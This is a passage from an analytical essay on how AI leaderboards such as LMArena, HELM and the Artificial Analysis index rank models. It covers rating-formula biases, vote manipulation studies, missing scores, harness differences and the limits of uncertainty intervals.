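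The audit has better evidence that old requests help predict new ones. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Arena limits how many times the most common requests can count. It strengthened this filter in July 2025 and said the filter removes about 10% of votes. This reduces the reward for preparing answers to common requests, but developers can still learn from the general mix of subjects.

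### Retired systems and changing requests

LMArena's public code listed 47 retired systems, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 systems had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 88% of downloadable systems, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of closed ones, a smaller difference than their emphasis on unfair treatment might suggest. The more serious problem for ratings is that so many systems all but dropped out while the requests kept changing. The non-English share of requests rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to 16% by December 2024.

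A retired system's rating depends on how it compared with others on the old requests, so it can mislead when the requests change. Suppose system B beat system O in 60% of battles when nearly every request was in English. The website then retires O, and soon half of the requests are in Russian, in which O would beat B 60% of the time. A new system, N, beats B in 60% of battles on this mixture. Bradley-Terry adds B's 70-point lead over O to N's 70-point lead over B, and puts N about 140 points ahead of O. But O and B would tie on the new mixture, so N should lead O by only 70 points.

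Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case with four systems and 2,000 battles. Retiring one system halfway through changed the order of the others. Because they invented the win rates, the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the real leaderboard. They also warned that retirements could split the systems into groups with no battles between them, but showed this only in simulation.

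*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people have also come to expect more from AI systems. Higher expectations should affect ratings less than changing requests do, because each voter applies them to both answers, but they could make "both are bad" votes more common.

According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena began anchoring its agent scores to a set of established systems in November 2026, so that a score no longer drops just because the average competitor has improved. Anchoring fixes the zero point of the scale but doesn't show how a retired system would handle today's requests.

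### Access to private testing and the rules since

LMArena denied that an unstated policy had favoured large companies. It said its rules for unreleased systems had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as the website had room for. But in the same reply, it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several versions, so the existing policy evidently didn't make this clear.

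LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased systems for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI and OpenAI. The audit counted only four from Cohere, but it covered a shorter period, and LMArena's count also included systems that interpret images. LMArena gave no figures for Meta or Google, which had the most private versions in the audit. The data therefore show unequal use of private testing, but they can't show whether smaller developers knew about it or whether LMArena ever turned anyone away, which LMArena's own records might show.

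Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any system it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the system's release. This policy covers more systems than LMArena's original plan, which applied only to developers that tested more than ten versions at once. But the plan required 2,000 new votes, and the current policy doesn't give a number. Arena also keeps a public list of retired systems, as it promised.

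Arena has not adopted the audit's two main recommendations, which were to publish every private score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers agents, still lets developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw systems before testing is complete. It no longer says that developers may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Removing that option makes the system in the arena more likely to be the one the public gets.

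### Manipulated votes

Ratings also depend on voters judging answers honestly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with Chatbot Arena's developers, found that a dishonest voter could identify an anonymous system from its answers with more than 95% accuracy for most systems. The researchers then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate how many dishonest votes it would take to move a system up the leaderboard. The simulated attacker voted only when the system it was promoting seemed to be in the battle, so most requests produced no vote.

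| Change in rank | Votes the system already had | Dishonest votes | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

At the time, Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no real attempt to do this.

Votes on battles between other systems can also raise a system's rating, because that rating depends on the ratings of its opponents. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 dishonest votes under ideal conditions for the attacker. Six systems rose about ten places on average when the attacker used every battle, but only four places when the attacker used just the battles involving the system being promoted.

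*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in a public sample of about 100,000 votes on 55 systems. Many systems could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 extra votes. Up to 10,000 extra votes could lift 23 systems by more than ten places, and the largest rise was 20 places. The same changes would take more votes on the live leaderboard, which has far more data. New systems are the exception, since they can join with only 1,000 votes. Fifty extra wins would add about 17 points to the rating of an evenly matched system with 1,000 votes, but only about 1 point if it had 20,000.

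Defences mostly make manipulation more expensive. The study with Chatbot Arena estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the website had no protection, although it has always had some. Accepting votes only on new requests would add about $2.20 per request, or roughly $450,000 for moving a model from fifth place to first. Requiring logins, limiting how often people can vote and checking that they are human also raise the cost.

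Catching dishonest voters by their choices is harder. A statistical test can spot people who vote at random when their favourite model isn't in the comparison, but not those who imitate ordinary users. In the study, publishing slightly inaccurate ratings to mislead the imitators exposed more of them but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite. Their best attacks still raised a model six or seven places, compared with about ten under the weakest filter. This filter also removes honest upsets, so it would make the leading systems look stronger than they are. Arena has removed votes from users with abnormal voting patterns since September 2025, and in January 2026 it began applying its filters for data quality and revealed model identities more consistently. It said this second change had little effect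 on the rankings.

### When honest votes break the formula

Even with correct labels, full disclosure and honest voters, the Bradley-Terry model itself would still introduce errors. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, so all three systems get the same rating. If an exact copy of C is added and every pair meets equally often, B's rating rises because it has another opponent that it usually beats, and A's falls because it has another that it usually loses to. B is now rated 35 points above C and its copy, and A 35 points below them, although no voter's preferences have changed.

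If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, adding a copy of a system would not change the expected ratings. Fleisig and colleagues measured the effect on rankings from real votes by adding ten copies of whichever system most helped a chosen competitor. Most competitors rose one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to fourth. A company that enters many similar systems could therefore change the order of its rivals, even unintentionally.

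*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested whether one score per system can explain Arena's votes, and found that it cannot for systems that give similar answers. The study found no sign that Arena's sampling of newly launched systems caused this failure, so fairer sampling alone is unlikely to fix it.

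## How static leaderboards have misused incomplete scores

Static leaderboards rank systems on fixed benchmarks, so votes cannot change the order. But the systems' scores may come from different tests, or from the same tests run under different conditions. Leaderboards usually combine these scores by averaging them.

### Averaging whatever is available

In the four-system grid, A scored 80% on Test 1 and C scored 70% on Test 2. If a leaderboard averages whatever scores each system has, A leads C by 10 points, although the estimate through B put C slightly ahead. Scoring 40% on Test 2 lowered B's average from 60% to 50%, although B was no weaker than before. B now ties with D, which beat it by 10 points on the only test they share.

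When two systems have taken different tests, the gap between their averages has two parts:

gap in averages = gap on the same tests + gap in how easy their tests were

B's scores suggest that Test 2 is 20 points harder than Test 1. If so, taking the easier test gave A a 20-point advantage, and without it A would trail by 10 points instead of leading by 10. Adding questions to both tests would make the averages more precise but would not remove this advantage.

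This kind of average also rewards developers for skipping hard tests. Any score below a system's current average lowers that average, even if it is the highest score on that test. If C took a very hard third test and set a record of 30%, its average would fall from 70% to 50%.

### Zeros, deletions and win rates

Leaderboards can treat the blanks in other ways, each of which gives a different order on this grid. The last row of the table converts the abilities estimated through B into scores on Test 1.

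| Treatment | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available scores | 80% | 50% | 70% | 50% | A, C, then B and D tied |
| Blanks count as zero | 40% | 50% | 35% | 25% | B, A, C, D |
| Only complete systems | | 50% | | | B alone |
| Mean win rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | A and C tied, D, B |
| Estimate through B | 80% | 60% | 84% | 69% | C, A, D, B |

Counting blanks as zero puts B first because it is the only system that took both tests, although every system that shared a test with it scored higher. On a suite of ten tests, a system that averages 80% on eight of them would get 64% and rank below one that averages 65% on all ten. A zero is reasonable if the system attempted a task and produced nothing usable, but not if nobody ran the test. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, separates the two cases in his own charts, marking a category with a missing input as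 "N/A" and keeping a reported zero as zero.

Software faults can cause missing answers to be recorded as scores of zero. Batzner and colleagues reran three systems on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's suite of leaderboards, and compared the results with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a system called Pythia were empty and scored zero because of the way the system had been hosted. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers and scored low, but above zero.

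Dropping incomplete systems gives a fair comparison of those that remain, but here only B remains. It can also remove the strongest candidates. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) switched off step-by-step "thinking" before testing systems in Arabic, and excluded any system that didn't allow this. This made the conditions more equal, but the best system for Arabic may be one of those they excluded.

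Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a system beats on each test, averaged across tests. System A gets 100% for beating B, its only rival, and system C gets the same score for beating both B and D. The score therefore depends on which rivals took each test, as well as on how the system performed.

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose mean win rate for *HELM Lite* because its tests used different scales. Some counted exact answers, while the translation test measured overlap with a reference translation. They argued that averaging such scores has no clear meaning, whereas a win means the same on every test. They conceded that averages are easier to understand, and that readers can't interpret a win rate without knowing which other systems were included.

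In March 2025 Stanford CRFM, the research center that runs HELM, went back to average scores for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. It said it did so because win rates depend on the set of systems being compared and can change with tiny differences in scores. Suppose 21 systems are scored on five tests, and on one test five systems are less than a point ahead of a sixth. If the sixth gains one point by luck, it passes all five, which raises its mean win rate by 5 percentage points but its mean score by only 0.2 points.

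The same mechanism magnifies the effect of training on a test. Gordienko and colleagues show that such training can close a gap in win rates by raising the trained system's rate and lowering that of each rival it overtakes. If one of 21 systems moves from eleventh to first on a test, its win rate there rises by 50 percentage points, and the win rate of each system it overtakes falls by 5.

Scores need a common unit before they can be averaged. HELM Capabilities includes a chat test graded from 1 to 10, which CRFM rescaled to 0 to 1. One point on that test therefore counts as much in the average as about 11 percentage points of accuracy on a mathematics test.

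### HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known static leaderboards mostly avoid averaging over unequal sets of tests because their operators run the tests themselves. They differ more in how they report uncertainty and handle changes to the tests.

HELM Capabilities ran every system on the same five benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674 and DeepSeek v3 with 0.665. CRFM's announcement gave no uncertainty intervals. Each benchmark had between 448 and about 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone would give each mean a standard error of roughly 0.007, which is larger than the 0.005 gap between first and second place.

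HELM publishes separate leaderboards for different sets of tests and numbers their versions, so old scores stay with the tests that produced them. This also helps when a test is faulty. In June 2026, Mai and colleagues added a correction to their Arabic results because a bug had left out the passages that some questions referred to. Version 2 of the leaderboard fixed the bug and slightly changed some scores, while the original announcement still describes version 1. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

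The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face closed in 2025, ran downloadable systems on a common set of tests and ranked them by their average score. Its main table showed no uncertainty intervals, and Kearns found that about 4% of its systems lacked some results. In 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests with harder ones, described in *Challenging Human-Level Models*, including murder mysteries and only the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems. It archived the old table, and systems needed new runs to join the new one. A system with a lower average in the new table therefore wasn't necessarily weaker than one with a higher average in the old table, though systems that appeared in both could be used to link the two sets of scores.

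### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the November 2026 version combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. If a system's online service fails to respond, the company retries up to 30 times, and it doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. But if every available service for a proprietary system blocks a question, the missing answer may lower the system's score. The company considers this effect too small to matter.

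The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, and by the end none of January's ten tests remained in its original form. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-5.2 led in January with 51 points, but a score of 51 on the current version comes from a different set of tests. When the company improved the grading of a physics test in November, it regraded every system. It has also labelled some totals, especially for older systems, as estimates awaiting a full evaluation, but the data it supplies to other software has not clearly included that label.

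One test in the index uses ratings from head-to-head comparisons. A system's rating R on this test, AA-Briefcase, contributes

(R − 500) / 2000

limited to between 0 and 1, with a weight of 15%. The company freezes R when it adds a system, so the system's total doesn't change each time a rival joins. But the ratings of two systems added months apart may come from different sets of opponents. If new comparisons would have lowered the older system's rating by 100 points, its total is 0.75 points too high. Raschka notes that the rating on the website can change after the freeze, so the published parts may no longer add up exactly to the official total.

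Three of the nine tests have only 40, 66 and 70 tasks. Even without AA-Briefcase, the choice of tasks could give the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. Systems are tested on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than that.

A static leaderboard can easily show this kind of uncertainty. Scale AI has printed a 95% interval beside each score. In mathematics, for example, the top system scored 96.6% ± 1.0 points and the second scored 95.6% ± 1.2 points.

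Some smaller websites do rank systems from tables with many missing scores. On RankedAGI, only about a sixth of the cells hold real results, and the site estimates the rest from similar systems. It attaches a confidence level to each estimate, gives estimates less weight than real results, and leaves out the least certain ones. This is better than averaging only the available scores, but the overall scores still depend partly on estimates.

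### Scores that developers choose to publish

Leaderboards that collect published scores depend on what developers choose to publish. Developers may omit benchmarks on which their systems trail, in which case the gaps are not random. They may also try several ways of asking the questions and report only the best score, which makes the published scores too high.

Selective reporting is hard to measure because the withheld scores are not public. Baack and colleagues' count of highlighted benchmarks shows how much freedom developers have in choosing which benchmarks to highlight, but not how much they gain from it. Ho and colleagues found a gap between advertised and unadvertised benchmarks, but it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

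Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that outside researchers got lower MMLU scores than developers had published. Liang and colleagues found the same for some of their results. They couldn't be sure why, because developers often don't publish their prompts, but they noted that developers sometimes use custom prompts, ask for extra reasoning or combine several attempts. A developer's higher score may therefore come from this extra help rather than from selecting a lucky result.

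Outside checks are least common on agent benchmarks, where they would be most useful because the setup matters more than on most other benchmarks. In the data behind *Evaluation Cards*, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Developers could commit to a set of tests before seeing the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reporting on chemical and biological tests varied considerably between developers. It recommends that developers publicly register in advance what evidence would indicate a substantial increase in risk. Scale AI limits a different kind of selection by featuring a system only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, so the developer can't study them and submit a better-prepared version.

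### One benchmark, several sets of conditions

Even if every developer published every score, scores on the same benchmark could still differ because of how the systems were tested. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score of 90.04%, using a method that samples several chains of reasoning and takes the majority answer if enough of them agree. It compared this with GPT-4's score of 86.4%, which came from ordinary prompting with five worked examples. With five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, so the choice of prompt changed which system ranked first.

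The software and prompts used by different leaderboards can also reverse an order. CRFM compared published results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| System | HELM | Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro's own leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% | 47.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.3% | 51.4% | 71.6% |

Llama leads by nearly 9 points on HELM, while Qwen leads on the other two. Score levels differ partly because the Open LLM Leaderboard subtracted the effect of guessing, but that adjustment can't change the order. HELM tested compressed versions of both systems and prompted them to reason step by step, which may have affected one more than the other. Qwen's developer reported 58.1%, well below the highest independent figure, so developers' scores aren't always the highest.

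Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which changing the harness moved scores by more than 5 points. Repeated runs with identical prompts differed by 1 to 3 points. In the four-system grid, adding 5 points to B's score on Test 2 removed most of C's estimated lead over A.

*Evaluation Cards* looked at 181 groups of results in which different organizations had measured the same system on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%. These groups are a small and probably unusual part of the record, since few scores have a second source. The 5% threshold also does not depend on how many questions each test has, so chance may explain some of the differences.

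A single correction for each harness would not always solve the problem. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, Batzner and colleagues compared two versions of Claude Opus in two harnesses. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised one version's accuracy and lowered the other's. A ranking of agents therefore partly ranks combinations of a model and a harness.

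### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, which Batzner and colleagues described in June 2026, is an attempt to record these conditions in a standard form. Each record covers one run and has four main parts:

- who ran the test, and whether they developed the system
- which system they tested and how they accessed it
- the settings, such as the temperature (which controls how much answers vary) and the maximum answer length
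- the results, including what the metric measures and whether higher or lower is better

An optional file holds the individual questions and answers. The project's software converts results from HELM and two other common harnesses, and contributors can also add scores from papers and leaderboards.

The store keeps conflicting scores. For example, it has both MMLU results for LLaMA 65B and shows that they came from different harnesses. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, but they can add a correction or retraction. Analysts have to decide which records are duplicates.

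The format accepts incomplete records because very few public results would otherwise qualify. Averaged over the 31 reporting formats in the store, only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% include the service or software that ran the system. *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on the same store, found that 96.5% of its combinations of system, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outside party reported a score, the outside parties gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none.

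Every Eval Ever can already help identify scores that should not be listed in the same column, though it doesn't run tests itself and can't recover settings that nobody published. In the rerun of HELM's tests, for example, it revealed that one benchmark had selected different questions from the official run, despite using the same recipe. With more complete records, analysts could also estimate the effect of each harness, as Arena does for the style of an answer. To compare two harnesses, they would need enough systems tested in both to tell whether the effect is similar for all systems.

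### When a plain average is enough

Maintainers have good reasons to prefer an average. Readers can check it with a calculator. In Raschka's snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, which average to its total of 26.0 after rounding. Developers can dispute the choice of tests or weights, but an average has no estimated slopes or priors to dispute. When every system has a score on every test, adding another system doesn't change the existing scores. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful than any other single measure.

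If every system answers the same questions, a fitted scale may add little. In the simplest form of item response theory, where every question has the same slope, a system's estimated ability depends only on how many questions it gets right, so average scores and estimated abilities always rank systems in the same order. On a test of recognizing offensive comments, CRFM found that the two measures ranked systems identically and had a correlation of 0.99.

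A plain average is adequate when all the systems have taken the same tests under comparable conditions, the reader accepts the weights, and the gaps between systems are larger than the likely error. I would also use one when a few scores are missing, if filling them in with any plausible values would leave the ranking unchanged.

When the grid has more blanks than that, a leaderboard can still compare each pair of systems by their average scores on the tests they share. On the four-system grid, this puts A, C and D above B, and C above D. It can't order A against C or D, because A shares no test with either, so ranking those pairs requires a new test or a statistical model.

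## Which uncertainty intervals can be trusted

A 95% interval describes how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated part of the evaluation. For Arena's ratings, that means collecting new votes from the same kinds of visitors. For a test score, it means drawing new questions of the same kind. The benchmarks, the harness and the developer's choice of what to publish stay the same.

Such an interval can be correct for the question it answers. The dispute is over how readers use it. Most want to know which system is stronger in general, and the interval may be far too narrow for that.

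### Six sources of error

An estimate of a system's strength can be wrong for at least six reasons:

- Questions: another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score.
- Answers: a system may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.
- Benchmarks: a grid with other benchmarks in it could favour other systems.
- System-by-benchmark interaction: a system may do better or worse on one benchmark than its overall ability predicts.
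- Test settings: harnesses, prompts and versions differ.
- Selective reporting: developers leave out bad results or publish the best of several.

The usual intervals include very different parts of this list:

| Interval | Questions | Answers | Benchmarks | Interaction | Settings | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a test score | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
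| Arena's rating interval | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Epoch AI's bootstrap for its ability scale | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| BenchPress's range for one missing score | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model with an interaction term | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a further term | No |
| Worst-case bounds | No | No | No | For missing scores | No | For withheld scores |

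Each Arena vote involves a new request and new answers, so the spread of the votes reflects variation in both. It also reflects how systems differ across kinds of request, but only for the website's mix of requests. Epoch AI's bootstrap resamples scores from the grid, so anything that makes a system's scores less consistent with each other widens its interval. The interval does not reflect anything that shifts all of a system's scores in the same direction, such as a better harness on every test. BenchPress bases its ranges on actual errors in predicting hidden scores, which include the effects of every difference in settings found among published results. The table omits Ho and colleagues' original error bars because they have no stated coverage.

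An interval can leave out errors much larger than those it accounts for. In an analysis of a public set of Arena votes, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* ranks the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had entered in the arena, between second and eighth. It ranks the version Meta released between 35th and 40th, 130 points lower. A reader who used the experimental version's interval to judge the released version would have been wrong by about 30 places.

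### What more questions cannot fix

In the four-system grid, C led A by 0.27 logits with a standard error of 0.44, which reflected only the limited number of questions. Suppose that each system's strength on a given test also varies around its ability with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The comparison uses four scores, so the standard error becomes

√(0.1935 + 4 × 0.25) = 1.09

and the 95% interval runs from −1.87 to 2.41. Unlimited questions would remove the 0.1935 but leave a standard error of 1.0.

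Adding questions therefore makes the usual interval worse. It gets narrower, while the real error hardly changes:

| Questions per test | Standard error from questions alone | Real standard error | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 7% |

An interaction of 0.5 is fairly high but plausible. Ho and colleagues' predictions typically missed by about 10 percentage points, or 0.4 logits near the middle of the scale, and part of that error came from the limited number of questions. With an interaction of 0.3, the usual interval for 100 questions would still cover the true gap only 75% of the time.

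Adding bridges reduces the error less than it did when questions were the only source of error. Ten bridge systems like B would lower the standard error from 1.09 to 0.82, because A and C would still have one score each. Running A and C on the same ten tests would lower it to about 0.25 without any bridge.

The same problem arises if we ask only which system would do better on Test 1. C has no score there, so we have to predict it from C's score on Test 2 and B's scores on both tests. The prediction's accuracy depends on how much the gap between B and C changes between the tests, which again involves four interaction terms and an error of 1.0.

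### Repeated attempts and related questions

The ordinary standard error of a score includes randomness in the answers, because each right or wrong answer reflects both the question and chance. If a system attempts each of n questions k times, the variance of its score is

(variation between questions + randomness within questions / k) / n

Suppose a system always solves 60 of 100 questions and solves each of the other 40 half the time. Its expected score is 80%. The variance between questions is 0.06 and the average variance between attempts at the same question is 0.10, so one attempt per question gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Ten attempts per question lower it to 2.6 points, and unlimited attempts lower it to 2.4.

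A leaderboard can understate its uncertainty by calculating its interval from the spread between repeated runs. Every run uses the same questions, so this spread leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In this example, the average of ten runs would seem to have a standard error of only 1.0 point.

Related questions cause a similar mistake. A reading test may ask five questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may miss all five. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

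SE² = (1/n²) · Σ over groups (Σ over the group's questions (s − average score))²

Here s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a system scores 80% by getting every question right on 16 passages and every question wrong on the other four. The ordinary standard error is 4.0 points, but the clustered standard error is 8.9 points, the same as for 20 independent questions. If all four scores in the comparison of A and C followed this pattern, the standard error of the gap would rise from 0.44 to 0.98, even without any interaction.

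Clustered standard errors work well only with a few dozen groups or more, and the analyst must know which questions belong together. Similar questions seem to be common. Llewellyn and colleagues measured how tightly questions cluster in meaning, on a scale where about 0.5 indicates random scatter and 1 indicates tight clusters. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they checked scored above 0.6, and MMLU's world history questions scored 0.90. However, a system's mistakes on similar questions may not be correlated, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the system's answers.

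The analyst also has to decide what counts as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 systems in three ways from the same MMLU answers, which covered 57 subjects, with 100 questions in each and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per system as independent, the systems were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the rank intervals overlapped, and three systems could each have been fourth. When they treated the wordings as the sample, the order was almost as clear as in the first analysis and nearly the same, even with only 57 wordings, equal to the number of subjects. The systems' relative strengths therefore varied more between subjects than between wordings.

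Treating subjects rather than answers as the sample can greatly increase the standard error. Suppose one system leads another by 1 point on average, they differ on a quarter of the answers, and the lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 6 points. If we treat every answer as an independent observation, the standard error is 0.07 points and the lead looks far too large to be chance. The standard error rises to 0.8 points if we treat the subjects as the sample, and chance could then easily explain the lead.

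Most overall rankings use MMLU as evidence about knowledge in general, and for that purpose variation between its 57 subjects is a source of error, but not for a reader who cares about exactly those subjects.

### Why a rating interval is not a rank interval

A system's rank depends on how close its rivals are, so equally precise ratings can give very different ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* gives these intervals for three of 45 systems in the Arena data:

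| System | 95% interval for the rating | Width | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1120 to 1133 | 13 points | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B, without thinking | 1038 to 1050 | 12 points | 9 to 11 |
| Mistral Medium | 1020 to 1032 | 12 points | 10 to 20 |

The method finds each system's rank interval by testing the gap between it and every other system, then counting how many are clearly better and how many are clearly worse.

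Each test is a chance to be wrong. Among 45 equally strong systems there are 990 pairs, and separate tests at the 5% level would wrongly declare a difference in about 50 of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This raises the number of standard errors that a gap must exceed:

| What has to hold together with 95% confidence | Comparisons | Standard errors needed |
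|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1.96 |
| All pairs of 4 systems | 6 | 2.64 |
| One system against 44 others | 44 | 3.25 |
| All pairs of 45 systems | 990 | 4.05 |

Holm's correction, which the study used, is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. It tests the clearest gap at the Bonferroni level, then relaxes the level a little for each further gap until one is not significant. The error guarantee applies to each system's rank interval separately, so with 45 systems a few intervals may still be wrong.

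The corrected intervals matched Arena's published rank spreads for about half of the systems and were wider for most of the others. They are this close because Arena's rule is already strict, ranking one system above another only when their intervals don't overlap. If the errors are independent and equal in size, this requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

Other methods give a guarantee for the whole ranking. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes intervals for all the Bradley-Terry gaps at once. If every interval contains its true gap, then every order the intervals support is correct and every rank interval contains the true rank. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to repeated updates. If a leaderboard had a 5% chance of a false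 order each week and the weeks were independent, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false order in a year. The extended guarantee keeps the total chance below 5%, however many updates there are.

Ties are especially hard for the ordinary bootstrap. If five systems are exactly tied for first place, each one's true rank is anything from first to fifth, so its interval should include all five ranks. But the system with the luckiest score will lead in many of the resamples, because they are drawn from the same data that gave it the lead. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* reports simulations with target levels between 90% and 98%, in which bootstrap rank intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. Intervals from the corrected tests covered at least 98% in both cases.

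### Why the top score is usually too high

When several systems are about equally strong, the top scorer probably ranks first partly because the questions happened to suit it. Its standard error doesn't account for this, because the formula assumes that someone picked the system before seeing the scores.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this bias on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks. Their method has four steps:

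1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the systems on them.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a full set of tasks has less noise than a smaller one.

Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains makes chance differences between systems with close scores larger than the observed gaps between them. Those systems then swap ranks much as they would if they were truly tied, which avoids the ordinary bootstrap's problem.

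Two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. A related check put the excess at 1.1 to 1.2 points, whether or not it allowed for similarities between tasks from the same software project. If 13 equally strong systems had independent errors, the top score would be about 3 points too high. The real bias is smaller because the systems tend to fail the same tasks and are not equally strong.

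The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer claiming a record should lead by more than the estimated bias. That standard is slightly too strict. The previous record was probably inflated too, so part of the bias cancels out.

On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, the estimated biases were 3.1 and 3.9 points. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

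Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking systems on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average bias in the winner's score fell from 2.4 points to 0.7. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true strengths, it fell from 1.4 to 0.2. The typical error in the winner's score fell much less, from 2.0 points to 1.6, because the correction removes the average effect of selection but not the ordinary noise.

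The ranking was also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 31% and 29% of the resamples, and the third system in 26%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals from first to sixth, and 13 systems formed a top group that the tasks couldn't clearly separate. At the 95% level, the group grew to 24. These intervals contain a stated share of a system's ranks in the resamples, but they aren't guaranteed to contain its true rank with that probability.

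The method needs a complete grid of scores, and selection bias is worse when the grid is sparse. Suppose 20 systems are equally strong. Ten have a standard error of 1 point, and the other ten have only a few scores each and a standard error of 3 points. One of the poorly tested systems will come first about 97% of the time. Partial pooling counteracts this bias.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

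Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes would have to be removed to change the top of an arena's ranking. Because trying every possible set of votes would take too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refit confirms any reversal they found, but the search may miss others.

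Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to change the top system on Chatbot Arena. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently more or less sensitive than those based on human judges. Rankings from MT-bench, a set of judgments by experts on carefully written requests, were more stable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the requests, but wider gaps between the systems could have the same effect.

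This test measures something different from a confidence interval. If system A wins 520 of 1,000 battles against system B, its lead is only 1.3 standard errors, and removing 40 of its wins, or 4% of the votes, produces a tie. If A wins 501,500 of a million battles, its lead is 3 standard errors, so A would almost certainly still lead in new votes of the same kind. Yet removing 3,000 of its wins, or 0.3% of the votes, would produce a tie.

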